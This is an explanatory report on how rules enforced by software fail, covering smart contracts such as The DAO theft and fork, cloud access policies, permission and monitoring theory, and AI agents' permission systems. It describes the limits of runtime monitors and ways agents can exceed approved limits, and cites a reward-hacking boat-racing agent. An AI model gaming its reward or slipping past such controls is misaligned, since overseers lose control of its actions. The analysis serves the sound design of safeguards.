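# How code-enforced rules have failed in smart contracts and access control, and what this implies for AI agents' permissions

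## Rules written in advance and enforced by software

An executable policy is a rule that people write in advance and software can apply by itself. One example is a program that sells a borrower's collateral once its price drops below a set figure, without anyone deciding whether to sell. A bank's lending manual is not an executable policy, because an officer has to interpret it for each customer. Executable policies govern smart contracts, which hold and move money on blockchains, and cloud permissions, which determine who may access which data. They are also used to automate compliance checks and, more recently, to limit what AI agents may do.

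Enforcing rules with software has much the same appeal everywhere. The same inputs give the same result at any hour, and nobody has to trust the person on duty. But the rule's author must decide in advance how to handle future cases, and the software applies the rule to an unusual case exactly as it does to an ordinary one.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies by many independent computers. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a smart contract is also an account. It has its own balance, but no user controls it and it runs as programmed, according to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation. Anyone can send it a transaction that calls one of its functions. If the function's conditions are met, the ledger changes, and by default nobody can reverse the change.

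Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", compared such a contract to a vending machine, and the documentation's sample contract models one. It starts with a stock of 100 cupcakes. The selling function checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. Only the account registered as owner can use the restocking function. A non-technical *Introduction to smart contracts* on the same site describes a contract that holds money for a child and blocks any withdrawal before a certain date, without needing a human to interpret the terms. It would block the withdrawal even if the child needed an operation the week before that date, unless the contract's author had included an exception.

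A contract cannot look anything up outside the blockchain. Collins explains in *Oracles* that every computer on the network has to run the same code and reach the same result, and an exchange rate fetched from a website might change between one computer's request and the next. An oracle fetches the outside fact and writes it to the ledger, where every computer reads the same figure. Some oracles combine several reports. For example, those of Maker, a lending protocol, take the median of the prices that a network of reporters submits. The contract still cannot itself check whether the figure is true.

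Prices matter most in lending. Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, studied Aave, the largest lender of this kind, whose contracts held about $34 billion in July 2025. Borrowers are anonymous and Aave cannot sue them, so each must deposit crypto assets worth more than the loan. The contract then tracks a ratio, the health factor:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

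*From Risk to Rescue* (2026) gives an example in which a user deposits $10,000 of ether and borrows $6,000. The threshold for ether is 80%, so the health factor is $8,000 ÷ $6,000, or 1.33. If the ether's value falls by a quarter, to $7,500, the factor drops to 1. Below 1, the loan is open to liquidation, the automatic sale of collateral. In practice, outsiders called liquidators trigger the sale. They repay part of the debt and receive the corresponding collateral plus a bonus.

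This has protected lenders well. Chiu and Danisman report no bad debt on the current version of Aave in 2024, compared with non-performing loans of 0.59% at the major US banks. But borrowers whose collateral the contract sold could lose 10–30% of the amount liquidated, counting penalties and price recoveries they missed. A bank officer might have given such a borrower another week. The contract replaces that officer's judgment, which cuts costs but, as Chiu and Danisman acknowledge, adds rigidity.

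People still keep several kinds of control over contracts. Holders of Aave's token vote on its settings and upgrades. A group that manages its funds and rules through contracts and token votes is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. An early one, The DAO, lost 3.6 million ether to an attacker in 2016. Other contracts are controlled by a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign. With a four-of-seven multisig, the group can lose three keys and still reach its money, while a thief would need to obtain four.

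A timelock is a compulsory delay between approving a change and the change taking effect. *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues for timelocks because nobody has time to respond to a bad action if it can run as soon as it is approved. Developers can also build in an emergency stop, a switch that blocks chosen functions. Using it is an override, meaning a human intervention that stops, reverses or suspends what the executable policy would do. Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security* recommends an emergency stop but notes that users must trust whoever controls it not to use it for their own ends.

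### Cloud permissions

When a user or program asks a cloud service to read a file or delete a database, an identity and access management (IAM) system decides whether to allow the request. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the system gathers every policy that applies to the request. According to AWS's summary of the logic, the system refuses all requests by default, except those from the root user, who has full access to the account. Other requests need an explicit allow to succeed, and an explicit deny overrides any allow.

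AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* works through a policy with two statements, both about actions within IAM itself. One allows `iam:Get*` and `iam:List*`. The asterisk stands for any text, so this statement covers every IAM action whose name begins with Get or List. The other denies `iam:*Report`, which covers every IAM action whose name ends in Report. The results for four requests are as follows.

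| Request | Allow matches? | Deny matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iam:ListUsers` | Yes | No | Allowed |
| `iam:GetOrganizationsAccessReport` | Yes | Yes | Refused, because deny beats allow |
| `iam:CreatePolicy` | No | No | Refused by default |
| `iam:GenerateCredentialReport` | No | Yes | Refused by the deny |

The two kinds of refusal look identical to the user but respond differently to later policy changes. If a colleague adds a policy allowing `iam:CreatePolicy`, that request will succeed, but if they add one allowing credential reports, the system will still refuse them because the deny still applies. The wildcard also covers any action whose name begins with Get, including actions that did not exist when the author wrote the rule.

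The usual guide for writing such policies is least privilege, the principle that each user or program should get only the permissions its task needs. Over-permission means having permissions beyond what the holder needs or uses, and researchers have measured how common it is.

### Compliance as code

Organisations must also show that they follow rules other people wrote. Traditionally, auditors checked this by reading documents and sampling systems. Compliance as code expresses a requirement as an automated check on a system or a case. For example, a firm might have a program inspect its storage settings every night instead of writing a paragraph stating that it encrypts its stored data. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) describes a common machine-readable format for security requirements and assessment results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology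 (NIST) developed the format to replace paper files and manual assessment with continuous checking. In FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, *Key Security Indicators* are meant to give measurable confirmation that protections work in operation, whereas a written control only defines what protection the provider must have.

In public law, the OECD working paper *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020) sets out "rules as code", the proposal that governments issue an official version of laws and regulations that computers can process directly. The effect of a mistranslated clause depends on what happens when a check fails. Some failed checks only flag the case for a person to review, while others decide the case automatically, so the translation error can determine the outcome.

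### AI agents and their permission rules

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model together with software that gives it tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion separates agents from the programs that IAM systems usually govern, whose calls a programmer fixes in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that an agent's user typically states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it goes.

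Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses standing rules, which someone sets before the agent acts and which apply to its later actions. An allow rule lets matching actions run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule makes the program stop and leave the decision to the user. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another matching rule is more specific, so a broad deny rule cannot have a narrow exception. The program around the model enforces these rules, so instructions to the model influence what it attempts but not what the program permits.

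Products differ in the order in which they check permission rules. Docker, whose software also runs agents, checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a user allows every command of the version-control tool git but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends work to a shared server. Claude Code asks before a push, but Docker's software lets it go ahead because the allow rule matches first.

When no rule settles whether an action is allowed, a person or a model has to judge it when it comes up. Case-by-case approval uses a person, and automated review, such as Claude Code's "auto mode", uses a model. Colleagues can read and test an advance rule before anything happens, but the rule has to be right about actions nobody has yet seen. A reviewer sees the actual action, but reviewing it takes time and attention. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*,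 reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and warns that manual review can become a habit. The company made automated review the default on several of its plans.

The two methods also overlap, because a judgment about one action can become a standing rule for others. When Claude Code prompts a user for permission to run a project's tests, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". For a command of this kind, the program saves the answer as an allow rule that covers later sessions in the same code repository.

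### Five ways an advance rule fails

Failures of executable policies differ a good deal in their details, but most of them fit one or more of five descriptions.

- The code departs from what its author meant. A Claude Code user who wants to allow `ls`, which lists files, and writes the rule as `ls*` with no space has also allowed `lsof`, a different program.
- The rule is faithful but meets a case nobody foresaw. A user lets an agent read certain records and use its tools to write a report, never having considered that one tool sends the records to another company for processing (the example adapts one from Zhou and Zhang).
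- The rule is sound but software feeds it wrong facts. An oracle reports a false low price for ether, and a lending contract liquidates a loan that had ample collateral.
- The power to change or invoke the rule falls into the wrong hands. An attacker borrows enough voting tokens to push a malicious proposal through a DAO, a danger that *Smart contract security* describes.
- People loosen or bypass the rule because it obstructs their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who tire of clicking "approve" and can turn to a setting that disables every permission prompt, which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

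The distinction is useful in practice because different failures need different repairs. Closer testing can catch code that doesn't do what its author meant, but it doesn't protect against a stolen key. A tighter rule may stop an unforeseen action, but it may also interrupt people more often and lead them to switch it off. One incident can also fit two descriptions. The contract that liquidated a healthy loan acted on a wrong price, but its author could have foreseen wrong prices and written in a limit. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result was a coding error or an unforeseen case, because that depends on what the author had in mind.

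### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what no advance rule could achieve under stated assumptions. It leaves open how often those assumptions hold.

Case reports, typically post-mortems by the organisation concerned or by security researchers, trace a failure step by step and are the best source on how failures happen. They can't show how often failures happen, because nobody writes a post-mortem of a contract that ran without incident. Court decisions test an account of events against opposing argument, but they address the legal question before the court under one body of law, and cases that settle produce no judgment. Official inquiries can often obtain internal documents and testimony, so they are unusually informative about how people used a system or worked around it, but they too tend to begin only after serious harm.

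Studies that scan thousands of contracts or permission settings supply the missing denominator for failure rates, but they seldom reveal what people intended. Chiu and Danisman had every transaction on the Ethereum version of Aave, yet still had to infer from patterns of borrowing and redepositing which users were making leveraged bets. Anthropic's 97% figure has the same limit, because it could come from attentive users who face mostly harmless commands or from users who have stopped reading them.

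Experiments can separate such explanations because the researcher varies one thing, such as who reviews an action, and holds the rest fixed. To do this, they generally use small tasks with known right answers, where participants have little personal stake and have not had months of routine to make them careless.

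## Theory: what can be settled before the case arises

Lawyers and economists argued about how much to decide in advance long before software could apply rules. They usually assumed that a judge or official would apply the rule and could notice when it led to an absurd result. A program cannot notice this, so some of their arguments are stronger for executable policies and others need adjusting.

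### Open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car or a bus, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of general rules and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a peaceful park, but they may never have considered whether that peace mattered more than children's enjoyment of toy cars, in which case better drafting could not have settled the question.

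Defining a vehicle as anything with a motor would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs. Hart still thought that most cases are clear, and that a legal system needs both rules that people can apply to themselves and questions left for an official to settle later. A program's author must either pick a definition that gives an answer for every input or write an explicit step that sends certain cases to a person, because vague wording cannot leave a question open in code.

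Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's example, objected that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. In his example, veterans want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban should apply. This is a worse problem for software than the toy car, because an author can tell a program to refer borderline inputs to a person, but the program would not refer the truck, which clearly fits the definition of a vehicle.

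### The cost of deciding early or late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle the answers in advance, but less work to apply.

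Suppose a company has to decide on requests to see customer records. It could spend $20,000 researching and writing a detailed rule, which a clerk applies at a cost of $2 per request. Or it could spend $2,000 on a standard that allows access "where reasonably necessary", which a manager applies at a cost of $20 per request. (These figures are invented.) The rule costs $18,000 more at the start and saves $18 per request, so the two break even at 1,000 requests.

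| Requests | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $20,400 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $202,000 |

The requests also have to be alike. Suppose the manager makes no mistakes, but the rule gives the wrong answer in 1% of cases and each mistake costs $300. The rule's errors then cost $3 per request on average, and the break-even point rises to 1,200 requests. If the rule is wrong in 6% of cases, its errors cost $18 per request, which cancels the whole saving, so the rule never breaks even.

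The company could add exceptions to the rule. If another $5,000 of drafting cut the error rate from 6% to 1%, the rule would pay for itself after about 1,530 requests. Kaplow stressed that how detailed a law is doesn't depend on when its content is decided. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely, although people often complain that rules are crude. He also counted the costs to the people who have to comply. They are more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires at little expense, which favours rules.

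If a program applied the company's rule at no cost, the break-even point would fall only from 1,000 requests to 900, and spending another $18,000 to translate the rule into code and test it would raise that to 1,800. Automated review could matter more, because it lowers the cost of judging requests as they arise. If a model could judge each request as accurately as the manager for 10 cents, even a rule that cost nothing to apply would need 180,000 requests to recover its extra drafting cost. Whether models are that accurate is an empirical question outside Kaplow's framework.

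### Gaps in contracts

Economists have studied the same problem in private agreements. A complete contingent contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why people almost never write one. The parties cannot imagine every situation, drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap because they expect to know more later. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. The parties probably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

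Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should plan for them, as people who write contracts do.

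Their main example compares a robot with a human mover. Both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room, and neither has instructions about vases. When a vase of water stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward function gives the vase no weight. The human walks around it because she understands that her contract includes implied terms, which courts and customs supply where the written agreement leaves gaps. She might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it.

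A longer list of instructions would not give the robot the same ability. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or that the vase might be sacred to those patients. They conjecture that an AI system will need some way to consult outside norms as a person does, but do not claim to know how to build such a system.

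Their argument concerns rewards, which shape what a system tries to do. Permissions limit what it can do regardless of its aims, so a locked door protects the vase even from a badly trained robot. But people who write permission rules also have limited foresight and limited budgets, and the software that enforces the rules doesn't add implied terms.

A contract cannot cover everything, so someone needs the authority to decide the rest. According to the economic literature, the parties do best when that authority goes to whoever's unwritten decisions affect the outcome most. In a permission system, the default assigns this authority. AWS refuses any request that no policy covers, while Claude Code can refer it to a person or a model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the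 practical ability to get one's preferred choice. A user who approves commands without understanding them has only formal authority.

### The case for commitment

So far, the one clear advantage of deciding late has been that the decider knows more. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a decider who knows everything relevant and has the right aims can still do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule. This is because other people act earlier, based on what they expect the decider to do.

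One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. But once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both. The same problem arises with patents. Once a product has been invented, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invent.

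Their central example is inflation. In their model, unemployment drops below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Take a natural rate of 5%, and let each percentage point of unexpected inflation reduce unemployment by half a point. Suppose society's loss is the square of the inflation rate plus eight times the unemployment rate. (The numbers are again invented; Kydland and Prescott used general curves.)

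| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 36 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 48 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 44 |

Whatever people expect, the government does better by choosing 2% inflation than 0%, and with these numbers 2% is its best choice. People can work this out, so they expect 2% and get it, and the loss is 44. A government that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment and a loss of only 40. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises how surprising it was that this problem arises even in a society of identical households, and not just under a greedy despot.

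The argument depends on people anticipating the decision. If borrowers expect a bank officer to give them another week when their collateral falls in value, some will deposit less collateral in the first place. A lending contract that allows no delay removes that temptation, so the rigidity that Chiu and Danisman count as a drawback is also part of what makes the contract work. An engineer who replaces failed disks can decide case by case without this problem, because disks do not fail more often when someone is known to replace them. With AI agents, the problem could arise if a toolmaker requests broad access halfway through a task, expecting users to agree rather than lose their work.

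Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare the effects of different rules and choose one that works well, preferably one simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from it. They also suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A timelock applies the same idea to a smart contract. Kydland and Prescott allowed for faster changes in emergencies. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem, because people will then try to predict what the government will treat as an emergency.

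### Whether a right can leak

Committing to a set of permissions is safer when people know, before the system runs, who could eventually gain access to what. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can work this out for every system.

They modelled a permission system as a table. Each row is a subject (such as a user's program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, subjects or objects. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives another process, Joe, the right to run Code and read Data.

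One cell of the table shows whether Joe may read Data now. Whether he could ever gain the right to change Data is much harder to determine, because the answer depends on every sequence of commands that anyone might run. Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it puts that right in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Many leaks are harmless, such as the one an owner causes by sharing a file. To get a useful answer, an analyst would first remove the trusted subjects from the table and then check what the remaining subjects could do.

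The proof by Harrison and colleagues shows how to build, for any Turing machine, a permission system that imitates it. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the permission system, subjects represent squares on the tape, rights represent symbols, and each command carries out one step of the machine. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that will happen. A procedure that could determine whether a right can leak in any permission system would do this, so it cannot exist.

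It may still be possible to prove a particular system safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. They compared the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No method works for all grammars, but people have proved that particular languages are unambiguous. They also gave a method for checking safety in permission systems where every command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems are unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about these one-change systems. A method also exists for any system in which nobody can create new subjects or objects, but it may be far too slow to use.

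Other designs are easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. Designers can therefore give up some flexibility to get a permission language that software can check automatically. Despite the theorem, an IAM system can still decide each request correctly under the policies in force at that moment.

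### What a monitor can enforce

A company that cannot predict everything a program might do can still monitor it as it runs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such monitoring can enforce. His monitor checks each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break the policy. It can use the record of what has happened so far, but not what the program would do later or would have done with different data.

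For example, a policy might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. It allows messages until the program reads one, then halts the program at its next attempt to send a message.

Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold. Whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone. A breach must be permanent, whatever the program does later. Every breach must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require, roughly, that some bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control qualifies because the bad thing is a forbidden operation.

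A monitor that sees only one run of a program cannot enforce a policy against revealing secret information. Suppose a program reads an employee's salary and then prints "approved". This reveals something about the salary only if the program would have printed something else for a different salary, and the monitor cannot determine that from one run. A monitor also cannot enforce a guarantee that every customer will eventually get service, because however long a customer has waited, service might still come. It can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

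A policy can meet the three conditions and still be unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. But it cannot enforce a rule that every request must get a delivery within three time units, because it cannot stop the deadline from passing. Schneider had noticed this problem with deadlines, and Basin and colleagues worked out exactly which policies are enforceable given this limit.

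Secrets can still be protected. Schneider's limits apply to mechanisms that only watch a program run, not to tools that analyse its code beforehand. A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy than the one people want. Banning every message after a program has opened the salary file keeps salaries from leaving by message, but it also blocks harmless messages such as a lunch invitation. At the extreme, a monitor that blocks everything would never violate a safety property.

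Even the simple ban on messages depends on how it defines a message. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send one, some of them deep inside it, and that the policy's author has to identify them all.

### From the approved policy to what the software allows

Zhou and Zhang, in their November 2026 survey of access control for AI agents, put a similar requirement in general terms:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

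Every effect the implementation allows must be one that the approved policy permits. P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as who received what, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits.

One of their examples shows how software can break this condition even when no component malfunctions. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would accept a message to Bob. Rechecking the credential wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the user's limits. The system has to include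 those limits in the mail service's checks or enforce them before the request reaches the service.

Software can sometimes verify the condition automatically. For this, Zhou and Zhang require that the policy and the descriptions of what each tool does use a suitably restricted language, that the translation never misses a possible effect, and that the agent cannot bypass the checks. The descriptions must also stay current. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company, its old description is wrong even if its name and inputs haven't changed.

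An implementation can satisfy the condition and still block some permitted actions, just as Schneider's monitor may block too much. The condition also takes the approved policy as given, so it cannot show whether the user approved the wrong thing. It also doesn't show whether the agent chose a sensible way to do the task. For example, an agent might analyse records on the user's own computer or send a larger set of them to an outside service. The second plan could need every permission it includes, even though the first would produce an equally good report. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest fixing the agent's permissions first and then having it look for a plan that stays within them.

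Their other main example concerns a limit that covers several agents. A user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. Schneider had shown that monitors working together enforce all their separate policies at once, but here that guarantees only that each agent makes at most one purchase. No monitor enforces the user's limit of one item in total.

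Zhou and Zhang's remedy is a shared record in which an agent must reserve an item before buying it. The system checks the remaining allowance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item allowed. A single agent can also exceed the limit by retrying an order that timed out, because the first order may have gone through. Online services often prevent this by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring repeats. That works for a program that resends the same request, but an agent may react to the timeout by changing the order or switching to another tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier.

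## Case reports: The DAO and the Parity wallets

A record of what someone may still spend is reliable only if the software updates it before paying out. The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, paid first and updated its records afterwards, and in June 2016 an attacker used this to take about 3.6 million ether. Investors recovered the money because most of the people running Ethereum agreed to change the ledger. In November 2017 a user deleted some shared code, which froze 513,774 ether in wallets made by Parity Technologies. Supporters of the wallets' owners proposed a similar rescue, but the money is still frozen.

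### A fund with no managers

The DAO sold tokens for ether and let the holders vote on which projects to fund. By 27 May 2016 it had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million and equal to 16% of all ether in existence, according to Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). Curators decided which proposals could receive money, but in principle the fund had no managers. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, quoted its terms, under which no explanation or other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees" beyond those in the code.

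To withdraw their money, investors had to split off into a "child DAO" (a new fund running the same code), wait about 27 days, and then complete a further procedure to turn their holding back into ether.

The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and two colleagues published the call for a moratorium three weeks before the theft. They asked the curators to stop approving proposals until someone had fixed seven problems, mostly with voting. For example, anyone who voted on a proposal could not leave the fund until voting closed. An investor who disliked a proposal was therefore safer leaving than voting no, and a large holder could push through a selfish proposal by voting yes at the last minute. One investor had 7.7% of the votes. If turnout reached only the 20% minimum, that investor would have 77% of the yes votes needed.

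The attacker exploited one of the seven problems listed in the warning, the danger that an attacker could follow investors into their child funds. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, recalls that the attacker exploited some of these problems, but the flaw that let the attacker take the money was not among the seven. A pause in approving proposals would not have blocked the theft, because the ether left through the withdrawal function.

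Experts already knew about this type of flaw. Sirer's colleague Andrew Miller had warned of it in August 2014, and the security firm Least Authority had described it in an audit of the system that runs Ethereum's contracts. R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance* recounts that on 12 June 2016, five days before the theft, Stephan Tual of Slock.it, the company promoting The DAO, announced that the discovery of such a bug put none of The DAO's funds at risk.

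### Paying before updating the balance

Sirer compares The DAO to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. This order is harmless at an ordinary machine because the customer cannot make another withdrawal before the deduction. On Ethereum, however, the recipient of a payment can be another contract, and receiving the payment can trigger that contract's code. The contract could therefore withdraw more money before The DAO had deducted the first payment.

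| Request | Recorded balance when The DAO checks | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second, during the first payment | 10 | 20 |
| Third, during the second payment | 10 | 30 |

The DAO set the balance to zero only after all these payments. If it had done so before paying, there would have been nothing left for the second request to withdraw.

The theft on 17 June took about $60 million, roughly a third of the fund. Ether's price fell from over $21 to about $13 within a day or so.

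Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* questioned whether this counted as a hack, though most people called it a bug. Calling behaviour unwanted requires a specification of the wanted behaviour, and The DAO's only specification was its code. The post also suggested that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would happily have kept it and cited the code.

An anonymous open letter, purportedly from the attacker, made the same argument in earnest. The writer claimed to have joined The DAO after finding "the feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and to own 3,641,694 ether under the terms of a smart contract. The writer also argued that any attempt to take the ether back would be a seizure of legitimate property. This reading of the code was hard to dismiss given the fund's own terms, although nobody who bought tokens had expected such a feature.

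### The waiting period

The stolen ether went into a child DAO, so the attacker also had to wait. Vitalik Buterin (2016), the creator of Ethereum, announced the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. Sirer had disliked the waiting periods because they trapped investors' money. Here they acted as a timelock, although nobody had designed them as an emergency measure.

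Leaving The DAO did not protect the remaining investors, because anyone who tried to leave would enter a child fund with the same flaw, where the attacker could follow. A group of "white hat" hackers, who act to protect the owners, therefore used the flaw themselves to move the rest of the money, originally worth about $100 million, to a fund they controlled.

Buterin also proposed a "soft fork", a tightening of the rules that takes effect if most miners adopt it. Miners, the operators whose computers added new transactions to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds, but they would not reverse any earlier transactions. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described the soft fork as a way to give people more time. Miners voted by adjusting the limit on how much computing each block of transactions could contain. If the limit was at or below 4 million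 units at block 1,800,000, the freeze would begin. Miners who did not update their software counted as voting against it.

Hacking Distributed (2016) explained that an attacker could exploit the freeze to clog the network at almost no cost. Miners collect a fee for the computing that a transaction needs. Under the new rule, they had to discard any transaction that touched The DAO and forgo the fee, even if they had already done the computing. They could not reliably screen out such transactions in advance, because no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. Harrison and colleagues had run into the same problem when they asked whether a right could leak.

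In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) confirmed the problem on 28 June and advised people to vote against the freeze, since no stolen ether could leave before 14 July. Within hours, miners reversed their votes and the developers withdrew the release, according to Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016). The soft fork was meant as an override, but it was also a new executable policy, written in about a week.

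### The hard fork

The remaining option was a hard fork, a change that the existing software would reject. Everyone running Ethereum would have to choose a version, and if some kept the old one, there would be two ledgers. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, that there was no right decision and that the foundation could not decide alone. An online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would decide whether the main Ethereum software followed the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87% at the last update.

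The fork took place on 20 July. The first 27 days had ended by then, but the money was still in the child fund. Hacking Distributed had estimated that turning such a fund's holdings back into ether took another 34 days. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether into a refund contract and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. Investors could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether, and had already collected about 4.5 million ether when Buterin wrote.

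The DAO fork erased no transactions, although press reports often call it a rollback. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the fork, describes a single transfer of balances that left the rest of Ethereum's rules unchanged. The theft is still on the ledger, followed by a transfer that no existing rule permitted.

The refund formula did not cover every case either. Some investors had paid extra for their tokens, for instance, so the curators had to distribute part of the money themselves. According to Gitcoin, about 75,000 ether went unclaimed for nearly a decade while six volunteers informally looked after the keys. In January 2026, when this ether was worth over $220 million, the volunteers announced a fund for Ethereum security. Most of the ether will remain available to claimants while the fund spends the income from it, according to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund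 Ethereum security*.

### The argument over changing the ledger

Supporters of the fork had practical arguments as well as sympathy for the investors. The attacker controlled about 5% of all ether, which Sirer considered enough to destabilise the whole network. Without any fork, the blog Hacking Distributed expected investors, who were among the earliest supporters of a new technology, to lose between 30% and 100% of their money. It considered a hard fork the simplest and most secure technical option, and the only one that would stop people from using the same flaw against each other.

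People who thought the fork illegitimate could also keep using the original ledger. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, noted that everyone who had held ether before the split now held coins on both ledgers.

Some users rejected the fork and kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence acknowledged that rescuing the investors had felt right at first glance. But Ethereum had advertised applications that would run exactly as programmed, free of censorship and outside interference. The declaration argued that no transaction was final if a majority could reverse a valid one because it disapproved of the result. It also argued that money works only if every unit has the same value, and the fork had made the attacker's ether worth less than anyone else's. It asked who should decide which holders deserve such treatment in a global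 network whose members have different laws and beliefs.

The dissenters also objected to the procedure. The organisers had first called the online vote unofficial and then relied on it. The fork also lacked protection against "replay", in which someone copies a transaction from one ledger onto the other, and exchanges and users lost money as a result. Morris (2016) reported in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* that other critics pointed out that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to gain from the fork.

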